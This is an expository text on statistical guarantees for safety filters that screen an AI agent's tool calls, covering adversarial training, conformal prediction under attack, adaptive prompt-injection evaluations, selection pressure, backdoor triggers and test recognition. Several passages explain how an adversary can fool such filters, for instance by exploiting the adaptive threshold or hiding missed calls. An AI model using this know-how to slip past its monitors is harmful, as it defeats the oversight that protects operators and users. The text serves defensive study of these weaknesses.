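*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) measured the same filter's failures on random inputs and on inputs found by deliberately searching for failures. A language model added one sentence to a story, and a classifier was meant to reject any sentence in which a person or animal got hurt. The system drew new sentences until the classifier accepted one. Injuries stood in for catastrophes because contractors could recognize them easily.

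Ziegler and colleagues trained the first classifier on about 166,000 labeled examples, mostly from fan fiction. They found that a very strict threshold, which rejected about a third of the proposed sentences, had a negligible effect on the quality of the stories. The filter reduced the share of sentences that introduced an injury from 2.4% to about 0.003%.

That figure is a share of all accepted sentences. The tool-call filter's 1% is a share of harmful cases, and by that measure the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries, or about 0.1%. On ordinary inputs, it therefore missed about a tenth as many harmful cases as a filter with a 1% miss rate would.

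Contractors then tried to write examples that contained an injury but that the classifier accepted, at first unaided and later with a tool that suggested wording changes likely to lower the classifier's score. Ziegler and colleagues added the successful examples, along with automatic paraphrases of some of them, to the training data and retrained the classifier. This process, called *adversarial training*, added nearly 19,000 examples.

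| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sentences with an injury | about 0.003% | about 0.002% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

If 0.003% of accepted sentences are failures, someone reading them at random would have to read about 33,000 to find one, which would take more than nine hours at one sentence per second. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes. Adversarial training doubled this to 26 minutes, which is an improvement but still not much of an obstacle to a determined adversary.

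The random test could not detect the improvement, because the difference between 0.003% and 0.002% is a single missed example and could easily be chance. A buyer who compared the two classifiers by their miss rates would have thought them equally good, although one took twice as long to break.

Testing on old attacks would have misled the buyer in the other direction, by making the final classifier look too reliable. It was robust to attacks that contractors had written against its predecessors. The time it took to find a new failure is a less optimistic measure of its reliability.

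The comparison between random and searched-for failures is not quite fair to the filter. Contractors could write the final sentence themselves, even one the language model would almost never produce, while a user of the complete system could choose only the beginning of the story. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this partly for convenience and partly because they expect future AI systems might try to get around filters. Many of the contractors' examples were also borderline, implying an injury without describing it. But the researchers found more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves, so the contractors' results don't show the worst a skilled person could do.

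The classifier had 304 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the time needed to find a failure would be different for a modern model. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to perform much better but to leave the situation "qualitatively the same". Their experiment can't settle whether they were right, but it does show that a classifier can have a very low miss rate on ordinary inputs and still have failures that people can find in less than half an hour.

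### Choosing which cases to attack

An adversary may be able to lower coverage without changing the question. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, by Yibo Hu and Hanyu Su, reports the experiment described earlier, in which coverage fell from 90% to about 74% when language models saw peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Only the text beside the questions changed, and this changed the probability that the models gave to the correct answer.

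Hu and Su calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then repeated each question with six invented remarks from other participants, all naming the same wrong option. In one run, 19.8% of cases lost coverage and 3.2% gained it, for a net loss of 16.6 percentage points.

Coverage fell by more than this average on questions that were already difficult. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor by averaging their probabilities. They ranked the questions by the probability that this predictor gave to the correct answer without any peers, and looked at the tenth of questions just above the calibrated threshold. Coverage on these fell from 87% to 47%, while coverage on all questions fell from 90% to 76%. Coverage on the tenth below the threshold was only 13% to begin with, so it could not fall much further.

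An adversary needs the correct answers to pick out that band, so Hu and Su also tested adversaries who didn't have them and who attacked only 10% of the questions.

| How the adversary chose the questions | Change in coverage on those questions |
|---|---|
| Lowest confidence reported by the system | −40.2 points |
| Largest prediction sets | −37.9 points |
| Lowest confidence of a separate model | −36.4 points |
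| At random | −14.3 points |

In the first case, coverage on the chosen questions fell from 92% to 52%. These were only a tenth of all questions, so overall coverage fell by about four points, from 90.1% to 86.0%. An operator who monitored only overall coverage would have trouble noticing. With 225 labeled answers, a four-point drop is about two standard errors, so an alarm set at two standard errors would go off only about half the time.

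The adversary in the third row could choose its targets without using the system because the same questions tend to be difficult for different models. Hiding the confidence scores would therefore not have prevented the attack.

The loss of coverage can also lead to wrong actions. In one design, a system acts on its own when the prediction set contains a single answer and otherwise asks a person. Hu and Su looked at questions where the invented remarks had changed the combined predictor's top answer from right to wrong. In 12% of these cases, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it without asking anyone. The figure was 71% for the largest model in the study, which has 32 billion parameters and was also the most confident before it saw any peers.

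Weighted conformal prediction can't fix this. Its weights depend on how much more common each kind of question has become, and none has. The operator could treat the peers' remarks as part of the input, but the adversary writes them and can change them as soon as the operator has estimated the weights.

Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored average coverage to 90% and raised coverage on the difficult band to 84%. But the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system could act alone on 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% with no pressure and the original calibration. Calibrating this way also requires the operator to know in advance what the pressure will look like.

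These results cover only multiple-choice questions and open models, and nobody attacked a working product. Gemma-2-9B kept its average coverage at 90%, though its coverage on the difficult band still fell from 87% to 71%. The figures for the band are also noisy. The combined predictor was tested on about 300 questions, so the band, which is a tenth of them, had only about 30. The 47% figure had a standard deviation of 21 points across random splits into calibration and test data.

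The size of the effect also depended on the target miss rate. At 5%, average coverage fell from 95% to about 86%. At 1%, it didn't fall, but only because the threshold was so loose that the sets included nearly every option. This result doesn't justify trusting a 1% filter that still lets most harmless calls run, because that filter's coverage could still fall.

If the tool-call filter's suspicion score comes from a language model that also reads the agent's recent messages and web pages, an adversary who can write some of that text may lower the score of a harmful call without changing the call. The operator could give the filter only the call, but many calls are harmful only in context, so the filter would miss more harmful calls even without an adversary.

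### Guarantees for changes of limited size

Robust conformal prediction extends the guarantee to inputs that an adversary has changed by a limited amount. Researchers developed it mainly for images. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports that changes to an image too small for a person to see can drastically reduce coverage.

The operator first defines which changes the adversary may make. For an image, these are usually all changes that keep it within some distance r of the original. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) defines robust coverage as a guarantee that the prediction set for a case, after any permitted change, contains the correct answer with probability at least 1−α, provided the original case is exchangeable with the calibration cases.

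The method requires a limit b on how much a permitted change to the input can raise any answer's score. The operator calibrates as usual and then adds b to the threshold. If the correct answer scored below the old threshold on the original input, it scores below the new one on the changed input. Coverage on changed inputs is therefore at least as high as it would have been on the originals with the old threshold, whichever permitted change the adversary makes.

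The filter blocks high scores, so the operator subtracts b from the threshold instead. Suppose the 10th lowest suspicion score is 0.30 and no permitted change can lower a harmful call's score by more than 0.05. A threshold of 0.25 then keeps the miss rate at or below 1%. If a permitted change could lower the score by 0.30, the threshold would have to be zero and the filter would block every call.

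Finding b is the difficult part, because a small change to a neural network's input can have a large effect on its output. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) solved this with *randomized smoothing*, which averages the scores of many copies of the input with random noise added. A small change to the input has little effect on this average, because the noisy copies of the original and of the changed input largely overlap.

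*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) passes the average score, which lies between 0 and 1, through the inverse of the normal distribution function. The transformed score can change by at most r/σ, where r is the largest permitted change to the input and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The operator therefore adds r/σ to the threshold on the transformed scale. On the original scale, a threshold of 0.90 rises to about 0.96 if r is half of σ, and to about 0.99 if r equals σ. Since the procedure keeps every answer that scores below the threshold, the sets grow quickly as r increases.

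The method's main drawback is large prediction sets, and *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) describes Gendler's version as prone to them. Adding more noise reduces the correction r/σ but makes the input harder to recognize, which tends to make the scores less informative.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues, 2024) avoids the noise by using software to calculate upper and lower limits on a network's output over all permitted inputs, then widening the prediction sets to allow for the worst case. The method works with several measures of the size of a change, and for predicting numbers as well as classes. In the paper's experiments, coverage was always above the target, and the sets were smaller than those of earlier methods. The guarantee still applies only to changes to the input within the stated limit.

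There is no agreed way to set a limit on how much an adversary may change free text. For images, pixel distance is a reasonable guide to whether the correct answer has changed, because a picture with slightly different pixels still shows the same thing. The number of changed words is a poor guide for text, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while rewriting every word may preserve it. An operator could set a limit of five changed words, and methods exist for data where the adversary may add or remove a limited number of items, but an adversary who can write a whole message has no reason to stay within that limit.

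The same is true of tool use. An agent can delete a file with one command, with a short program, or by overwriting it, and these calls have little text in common. Any limit wide enough to include all of them would probably include many harmless calls, which the filter would also have to block. Ziegler and colleagues let their contractors write anything instead of trying to set such a limit. They explain that they couldn't use formal verification because they couldn't state their definition of failure formally.

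Robust methods can still help where the system restricts the adversary. Suppose an adversary controls only one field of a call, and that field accepts 50 values. The operator can score all 50 versions of each of the 999 calibration calls and keep the lowest score for each call. Setting the threshold at the 10th lowest of these scores keeps the miss rate within 1%, whichever of the 50 values the adversary picks. Computing the 49,950 scores takes little work, but the lower threshold will cause more false alarms.

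Even then, the guarantee assumes that the original call was exchangeable with the calibration calls. It covers an adversary who alters a case, but not one who also chooses which case to alter. An adversary who can choose will pick a kind of call that the filter already misses, much as the adversaries in Hu and Su's experiment picked the most difficult questions. Robust conformal prediction accounts for the worst-case change to each case, but its guarantee is still an average over cases.

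### Guarantees for any sequence of cases

Another way to handle adversarial users is to drop the exchangeability assumption. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts the threshold after every case, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, including one that an adversary chooses.

The method replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working rate αₜ, which sets the threshold for case t. After each case, it updates the working rate:

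αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the procedure made an error on case t and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. An error makes the next threshold stricter, and a correct result makes it slightly more lenient. If αₜ falls below zero, the procedure keeps every answer, so the next case can't be an error.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after T cases the observed error rate differs from α by at most

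(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT).

"Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift" uses γ = 0.005 in its experiments. For the tool-call filter, with each harmful call as a case and both α and α₁ equal to 1%, that value guarantees that the observed miss rate after T harmful calls is within 199/T of the target. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point takes 19,900 harmful calls, or 199 days at 100 harmful calls a day.

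This bound covers errors in both directions, and the operator mainly cares about having too many misses. The same proof gives a much better limit on those. Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.00495 and each blocked harmful call raises it by 0.00005. Since αₜ starts at 0.01 and can never fall below −0.005, the number of misses among T harmful calls is at most

T/100 + 3.

Out of 10,000 harmful calls, at most 103 can run, and this bound assumes nothing about the adversary, the model or the data. The method also works well in practice on financial data, where the truth soon becomes known. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much stock prices would fluctuate, with a coverage target of 90%. On four stocks for which a fixed miss rate clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, the adaptive method kept coverage over two-year periods close to the target.

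However, the limit on total misses does not restrict when an adversary can cause them. Each blocked call raises αₜ, so an adversary can send obviously harmful calls to loosen the threshold, then use the accumulated allowance for misses all at once. The table assumes that the calibration set stays fixed and that the adversary has found a call that scores below every call in it.

| Obvious harmful calls blocked first | Working rate αₜ afterwards | Misses in a row before the filter blocks everything | Miss rate over the whole sequence |
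|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 13 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 104 | 1.0% |

In the last row, 104 harmful calls run one after another, yet the long-run miss rate almost exactly matches the operator's target. The adversary can also save the permitted misses for the most damaging calls, because the method counts missing a database deletion the same as missing a draft deletion.

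An adversary may even want the filter to become stricter. After three early misses, αₜ is −0.00485, and the filter blocks every call, including harmless ones, until it has blocked 97 more harmful calls and αₜ has returned to zero. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, this takes about 970,000 calls, or nearly a day for an agent that makes a million calls a day.

The guarantee is possible because it depends only on the record of errors. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) makes this explicit for a later version of the method. The guarantee holds whether the prediction sets are good or bad, provided that they grow and shrink as αₜ changes. For example, a filter that repeatedly blocked everything for 99 harmful calls and nothing for the hundredth would exactly meet a long-run miss rate target of 1%.

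Later work also limits errors over shorter periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) derives a bound on local coverage from a bound on the working rate, but the derivation assumes that coverage changes smoothly with the working rate. The assumption may be reasonable for stock prices. It fails when an adversary keeps sending one particular call, because coverage then jumps at the threshold where the filter switches between blocking that call and letting it run.

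The most serious obstacle for the tool-call filter is that the method needs feedback after each case on whether it made an error. When the method predicts stock prices, that feedback arrives on the next trading day. But if the filter allows a harmful call and nobody notices, the error is never recorded, and an adversary has a strong incentive to keep such calls hidden.

Partial feedback can be worse than none. If reviewers check only blocked calls, each harmful call they confirm counts as a correct result and raises the working rate αₜ by 0.00005, while missed calls are never recorded. After 10,000 confirmed calls, αₜ has risen from 1% to 51%. The filter would then let about half of ordinary harmful calls run, but its recorded miss rate would be zero. An operator who wants to use the method against adversaries therefore has to review calls that ran, and review them well enough to find disguised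 harmful ones.

### Testing against people who adapt

Neither kind of guarantee covers an adversary who can write free text and hide the results, so the operator has to rely on tests in which people or programs attack the actual filter. A fixed set of attacks is a poor substitute for attackers who adapt to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 recent defenses for language models, although most of the 12 had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

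Not every defense does worse against an attack designed to beat it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defense that works outside the language model. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defense and 4.2% with Progent. An attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers wrote this single attack by hand, so a more persistent adversary might do better. Progent also reduced the agent's success rate on one group of office tasks from 56.3% to 28.5%, and protected runs needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

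The gap between results on fixed and adaptive tests also depends on how hard the attackers try. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50.0% against defenses that did well on fixed attacks. That gap is large but smaller than the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The defenses and models differed between the two papers, so their figures are not directly comparable. Each figure is a lower limit on what an adversary could achieve, since a stronger attack might succeed more often.

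A test with adaptive attackers can support a statistical limit if the operator counts attackers instead of calls. Suppose 299 people, working separately, each spend a day trying to get a harmful call past the filter, and all fail. By the same calculation as for clean trials, the operator can be 95% confident that a new attacker has at most a 1% chance of success. Each attacker may learn from every attempt during the day, because the whole day counts as one trial.

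This limit applies to attackers who resemble the 299 in skill, tools, access and time. If the 299 could see only whether a call ran, the result doesn't cover someone who can see the suspicion score. It also doesn't cover someone who spends a month on the search. A vendor who claims a filter has withstood attack should therefore be able to state how many people attacked it, how long each had, what they could see, and whether the filter has changed since.

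Such a test is expensive, but it would quickly expose a weak filter. At an average of 26 minutes per failure, a contractor attacking the final classifier of Ziegler and colleagues would find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. For a stronger filter, a low limit per attacker can overstate the protection, because real attackers don't work separately. If 1,000 people attack the filter and each has a 1% chance of getting through, about ten will succeed, and any of them can publish a working call for the other 990 to use.

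## Judging a guarantee when the system itself optimizes

The calls that a filter misses can become common even without an adversary searching for them. Many AI systems draft several outputs and keep the one that scores best on some objective, and training selects in a similar way over millions of outputs. If missed calls tend to score well, their share grows. A system may also behave differently in tests than in use, in which case the calibration calls are poor evidence about the calls it makes in use. The two problems need separate treatment because an operator can often limit selection, while a difference between tests and use may stay hidden until deployment.

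### Choosing the best of k candidates

Suppose the agent has misunderstood its task and is about to delete a table of customer records. It drafts k versions of the call, and a scoring model picks the one most likely to complete the task. A blocked call can't complete the task, so a scoring model trained on past outcomes will tend to prefer versions that run, which for a harmful call are the versions the filter misses.

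Assume each draft, taken on its own, has the same distribution as the calibration calls. The chosen call can be a miss only if at least one of the k drafts is, which has probability at most k times 1%. The same argument works for any other kind of call, so the density ratio M is at most k and the miss rate is at most kα, whether or not the drafts are independent. If they are independent and the scoring model always picks a miss when there is one, the miss rate is 1 − (1−α)^k.

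| Drafts (k) | Score unrelated to misses | Half of all misses in the top-scoring tenth | Score always prefers a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5% | over 99.9% |

The third column is probably closer to practice than the last. It assumes that half of the misses are in the highest-scoring tenth of drafts, which makes the miss rate there 5%, and that the score doesn't distinguish misses from other drafts within that tenth. Under these assumptions, generating more drafts can't push the miss rate above 5%. The harm from selection depends on what the highest-scoring drafts have in common, and a coverage guarantee provides no information about that.

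Training can have the same effect as a very large k. Suppose a developer uses a score to pick the better of two drafts for each task, trains the model to imitate the chosen drafts, and repeats this ten times with the same score. If the imitation is exact, each round at most doubles the probability of any kind of output, and ten rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 1,024 drafts. An operator who sees the finished agent submit one draft per call might think k is 1.

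An operator who knows the number of drafts, k, that the agent chooses among can calibrate at α/k, but with α = 1% and k = 1,000 this takes at least 99,999 harmful calls. Calibrating on calls that the agent submitted after selection is usually better. Those calls are exchangeable with future submissions if the agent and its scoring model stay the same and the filter's threshold doesn't affect which draft the agent chooses. If the agent can try its drafts on the filter until one runs, the operator can instead calibrate on the lowest suspicion score among the k drafts for each of 999 harmful tasks, as with the field that accepts 50 values. This limits the chance that any draft gets through to 1% per task. Both alternatives to α/k fail once further training changes the drafts.

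### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Another approach is to limit the optimization itself. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximizes utility.

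With q = 0.1, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as probable as it was under the trusted distribution, and the rest have probability zero. M is therefore 1/q, or 10. As long as the measure of harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most ten times that of following the trusted distribution. This holds for any such measure, including one that counts harms nobody thought to write into the utility function.

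One of MIRI's examples is a system for curing cancer that might lower the cancer rate by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. If one in a million plans from the trusted distribution does this, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses such a plan at most one time in 100,000, however high its utility score. A maximizer would choose it every time if it scored highest. An old objection to agents that settle for a good enough result is that they might get it by building a maximizer. By the same reasoning, a quantilizer will rarely do this if the trusted distribution rarely includes it.

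Choosing the best of ten drafts also has a limit of M = 10, but its choice averages only the 91st percentile of the trusted distribution, compared with the 95th for a 0.1-quantilizer. According to MIRI, quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same kind of limit on harm.

However, the limit applies to brilliant actions as well as terrible ones. If only one trusted plan in a million would cure the disease, a 0.1-quantilizer finds it at most once in 100,000 attempts on average. Lowering q to 0.001 makes success up to 100 times more likely, but it also raises the limit on harm by the same factor.

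The trusted distribution has to be safe, and MIRI stresses how much depends on its choice. Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Part of the difficulty is that increases in probability multiply across steps. An agent that quantilizes each step of a five-step task with q = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence of steps 10⁵ times as probable as it is under the trusted distribution. Quantilizing the task as a whole limits the increase to a factor of ten, but the operator then needs samples of complete tasks from the trusted distribution.

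For the tool-call filter, the factor of ten applies to the share of *all* calls that are both harmful and missed. If one call in 10,000 is harmful and the filter misses 1% of those, then one call in a million is harmful and missed, and a 0.1-quantilizer can raise that share to at most one in 100,000. The miss rate among harmful calls could still rise far above 10%, because the quantilizer's selection may remove most of the harmful calls the filter would have caught.

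### Designs chosen by a model that learned from the same data

A protein engineer measures the brightness of some proteins, fits a model to the results, and uses the model to propose a brighter protein. The model's prediction for that protein is suspect, because a search for high predictions finds both proteins that really are bright and ones whose brightness the model overestimates.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, showed how to put a valid interval around such a prediction. They call the situation *feedback covariate shift*, meaning that the distribution of new inputs depends on the training data, while the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. The second condition is reasonable here because a protein's brightness doesn't depend on the training data.

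The method extends weighted conformal prediction. Ordinary density ratios don't work as weights here because the measured proteins influenced which protein the algorithm proposed. The method instead calculates each measured protein's weight from a hypothetical swap, in which that protein is the new design and the actual design is part of the training data. The weight is the probability that the algorithm, refitted after the swap, would propose the measured protein, divided by the probability of drawing that protein in the original sample. These weights restore the symmetry between old and new cases that the usual proof requires, so the resulting interval has its promised coverage for any regression model and any number of measurements.

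The engineer must be able to calculate both probabilities. It helps that the engineer wrote the design algorithm and often also chose the random mutations that produced the first batch. The algorithm must also propose only proteins that could have appeared in that batch.

Fannjiang and colleagues ran their experiments on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Earlier researchers had measured all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, so the true brightness of every possible design was known. They trained the model on 96, 192 or 384 of these measurements, and the algorithm then drew a design with probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness). At λ = 0 there is no optimization. At λ = 6, a protein with a predicted brightness 0.5 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely to be drawn. Computing one interval naively from 96 measurements would require refitting the model 10,767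 times, once for each protein and each of 111 possible brightness values. For the simple linear models in these experiments, 97 fits are enough.

Stronger optimization makes the intervals less informative. The new design also has a weight, and if its share of the total weight exceeds α, the method can't rule out any value. With 96 measured proteins of average weight 1 and a target of 90% coverage (α = 10%), a design with a weight of 11 has a share of 11/107, or 10.3%, so its interval includes every possible brightness. The guarantee still holds, but to get a useful interval the engineer needs a less ambitious design or more measurements.

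A separate calibration set simplifies the problem, because the model's design distribution is fixed once the model is trained, and ordinary density-ratio weights are then valid. The tool-call filter already has a separate calibration set, so its operator would need only the density ratio for harmful calls.

Engineers are likely to use the intervals to choose a design algorithm. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend this use and suggest, for instance, comparing values of λ and picking one with high predictions and acceptable uncertainty. Prinster and colleagues, among them Fannjiang, later pointed out that using prediction sets to select a policy creates a further dependence on the data, which invalidates the guarantee. The error resembles calibrating two finished models and keeping the one that did better on the calibration set. The intervals remain valid for an algorithm chosen in advance.

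### Letting a safe policy limit a new one

*Conformal policy control*, the main subject of the paper by Prinster and colleagues, makes this choice part of the calibration. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The method takes an old policy known to be safe enough and a new, optimized one, and determines how far the agent may move from the old policy towards the new.

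1. Run the safe policy and record its actions and whether each one broke a constraint.
2. Train the new policy by any method.
3. For a limit β, define a mixed policy that gives each action the new policy's probability or β times the safe policy's probability, whichever is smaller. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Start with a very small β, which reproduces the safe policy, and raise it gradually. At each value, estimate the mixed policy's violation rate by reweighting the recorded actions, and count the next action as if it had the worst possible outcome.
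5. Stop before the estimate first exceeds the limit α, and use the last β that passed.

Suppose the safe policy takes a forbidden shortcut 2% of the time and the new policy takes it 60% of the time. At β = 1, the mixed policy gives the shortcut a weight of 0.02 and everything else a weight of 0.40, so it takes the shortcut 4.8% of the time. At β = 2.2 it takes the shortcut 9.9% of the time, and at β = 30 it is the same as the new policy. With a 10% limit and plenty of data, the method would settle near β = 2.2. The agent can follow the mixed policy without calculating the rescaled probabilities by drawing an action from one of the two original policies, accepting it with a suitable probability, and repeating until it accepts one.

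The method works because the agent knows exactly how its own behavior will change, even though it doesn't know how the world will respond. The operator of a filter under attack doesn't know the adversary's next move that precisely.

A small limit allows little change from the safe policy, because the pessimistic allowance in step 4 grows with the weight that the next action might have. With 999 recorded actions and a limit of 1%, this weight can be at most about ten times the average if the safe policy never broke a constraint in the record, and less if it did so even once. An operator with about a thousand records can therefore permit roughly as much optimization as choosing the best of ten drafts.

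The guarantee also has a term for instability. If violations count as 1 and everything else as 0, and α is at most one half, the expected violation rate is at most

α + (1 − α)ε,

where ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 20% and ε = 1%, the limit is 20.8%. With α = 1% and the same ε, it is almost 2%, so an operator who wants a strict limit needs a very stable procedure.

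The other assumptions are substantial too. The safe policy's true violation rate must already be at most α, and the distribution of situations the agent meets must not change. The operator must also be able to calculate the probability of any action under each policy. This is hard for a language model that reasons before it acts, because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same tool call, and the call's probability is the sum over all of them. The exact weights in the theorem require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations, and the proof doesn't strictly cover the procedure as run.

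In one set of experiments, a program chose which data to learn from while trying to avoid a forbidden region. Policy control kept violations at the 20% limit on all three data sets, and the model's prediction error still fell. On some data sets, the error was lower than without control.

A harder test used a language model with 14 million parameters to improve sequences of 32 tokens, as a stand-in for designing biological molecules. Sequences that broke fixed rules were worthless. Without control, the share of such sequences soon rose above 80%, although nobody had trained the model to produce them. Moderate control, with limits above 60%, slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

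These results are encouraging for limits of 20% or 60%, where a little caution also saves effort. They provide little evidence about a 1% limit, where the agent would have to stay close to its old policy and could lose most of the benefit of training the new one.

### Models that change during use

Policy control recalibrates each new policy before the agent uses it. Some organizations continually update a model on its own recent work and may want a limit that holds at every moment. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that retrains a question-answering model every week, under a contract that allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and citations.

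The method releases an answer only if the model's confidence passes a threshold. For each of 15 possible thresholds, it runs a betting test like the one for exchangeability, starting with a capital of 1 and betting against the hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe. Each answer that would be released at that threshold increases the capital a little if it passes the check and reduces it by more if it fails. The threshold is certified once the capital is high enough. The system uses the most permissive certified threshold and releases nothing if there is none.

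These tests work without exchangeable data, but they require that updates take effect only between rounds and that answers with lower confidence fail more often. If both conditions hold, then with high probability the failure rate among released answers never exceeds α plus a margin. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of released answers, though changes in the model between certifications can increase it.

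On eight question sets from medicine, law, finance and other fields, with failure-rate limits between 5% and 25%, the method released 29–72% of answers and kept the failure rate below the limit in every run. In five further experiments with models that kept learning during the test, with limits between 15% and 40%, it released at least half of the answers. The main drawback is that it withholds answers, many of them correct.

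The method did less well when the researchers deliberately put the data in a difficult order. It never exceeded the limit in 16 such tests, but it released nothing in nine of them. The paper's abstract claims that the method avoided this outcome in every test, which contradicts the paper's results table.

Strict limits on failures also take many answers to certify. Under the betting rule in the paper's main text, with 15 thresholds and a 5% error allowance for the tests, a threshold must reach a capital of about 490 to be certified. With a 5% limit on failures, that requires at least 2,200 answers in a row that pass the check. With a 1% limit, it requires about 61,000, because a success is weaker evidence when the limit requires nearly all answers to succeed.

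The automatic check is a bigger difficulty for the tool-call filter. If a reliable check for harm could run before each call, the operator could block every call that failed it, without needing a threshold. The method is most useful when the check finishes after the system has acted. Even then, as Khosravi and Huo acknowledge, the guarantee covers only failures that the check detects.

Training makes this limitation worse because the models learn from the same check that is later used to certify them. If the check passes some harmful answers, training rewards those along with the good ones. Their share may then grow while the measured failure rate falls, so the certificate could look better as the system becomes more harmful. Reviewers who examine a random sample of passed answers can discover this, but only if they can recognize harm that the check misses.

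### When behavior differs between tests and use

All of these methods start from data on how the system behaves. But a model can behave well throughout testing because the tests lack some feature that is common in deployment. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how wrong an evaluator could be in that case.

The argument compares two models. One is safe. The other gives exactly the same answers except on certain trigger inputs, where it does harm. A trigger has probability ε in tests and a larger probability δ in deployment. L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and all others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator runs m random tests, sees only the outputs, and estimates the loss in deployment. For at least one of the two models, the expected error of this estimate is at least

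(δL/4)(1−ε)^m.

With probability (1−ε)^m, the tests contain no trigger, so the two models produce identical results. Their losses in deployment still differ by at least δL, so any single estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

Let ε be one in a million, m = 100,000, δ = 10% and L = 1. The tests then have about a 90% chance of containing no trigger, so the bound is 0.1/4 × 0.905, or about 2.3 percentage points. (Averaging the error over the two models directly gives 4.5 points, so the published constant is not the best possible.) By the rule of three, 100,000 tests without a failure would ordinarily imply a failure rate below 0.003%, but the unsafe model would probably pass them all and then fail on a tenth of its inputs in deployment.

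The density ratio M is at least δ/ε = 100,000, so the Mα inequality provides no useful guarantee. The evaluator would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger.

This doesn't require intent. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that developers tested with hardly any snow and then sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter. For the agent, a trigger might be real payment credentials, which its developers sensibly keep out of the test environment.

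The result implies less than the paper's title suggests. It concerns the worse of two models that Srivastava constructed for the purpose, and Srivastava says it doesn't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The two models must match exactly on every input outside the trigger set, whereas a real model with a serious fault may show traces of it elsewhere. The paper is a single-author preprint that still has drafting notes in one proof ("Actually, take a cleaner route"), and it contains no measurements of real models.

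The formula also applies only to random tests, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who thinks of testing the car in snow. For an evaluator who chooses each test based on earlier results, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound of (εL/4)(1−mε), which is about 0.2 in a million with the same numbers. The construction behind this bound places the triggers at random, which on average makes them as rare in deployment as in tests, so missing them matters little.

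Another theorem describes triggers that evaluators cannot realistically guess. Each input contains two strings, and the model misbehaves if a secret function turns one string into the other. Whoever controls the deployment inputs has a key for producing such pairs. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, an evaluator with neither the key nor access to the function has practically no chance of producing one. The theorem describes sabotage by someone who can plant a trigger in the model and later supply it, but it is a poor model of accidental faults, which nobody has tried to hide.

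Srivastava suggests using a probe inside the model to detect when the trigger is active. The number of samples needed then depends on the probe's accuracy instead of the trigger's rarity. With a probe of quality 0.9, where 1 is perfect, the paper's formula requires about 1.2 million deployment samples and as many test samples to estimate the loss within one percentage point at 95% confidence. If reviewers could judge deployment samples directly, averaging the losses on about 18,000 of them would give the same precision. The probe is therefore more promising as an alarm than as a way to measure risk.

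### What recognizing a test says about intent

The trigger that worries AI safety researchers most is the absence of signs of a test. A model that could tell tests from real use might behave well only in tests. To judge how serious this is, an evaluator needs to know how often the model recognizes a test and how much its behavior changes when it does.

Whether a model recognizes a test and whether that recognition changes its behavior have to be measured separately. To measure recognition, an evaluator can show the model a mixture of test and real transcripts and ask which is which, or count how often its written reasoning mentions that a scenario looks artificial. The count can miss cases, because a model may recognize a test without writing anything about it. Neither method shows whether recognition affects what the model does. To measure that effect, the evaluator has to run the same task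 with and without the telltale signs and compare the results.

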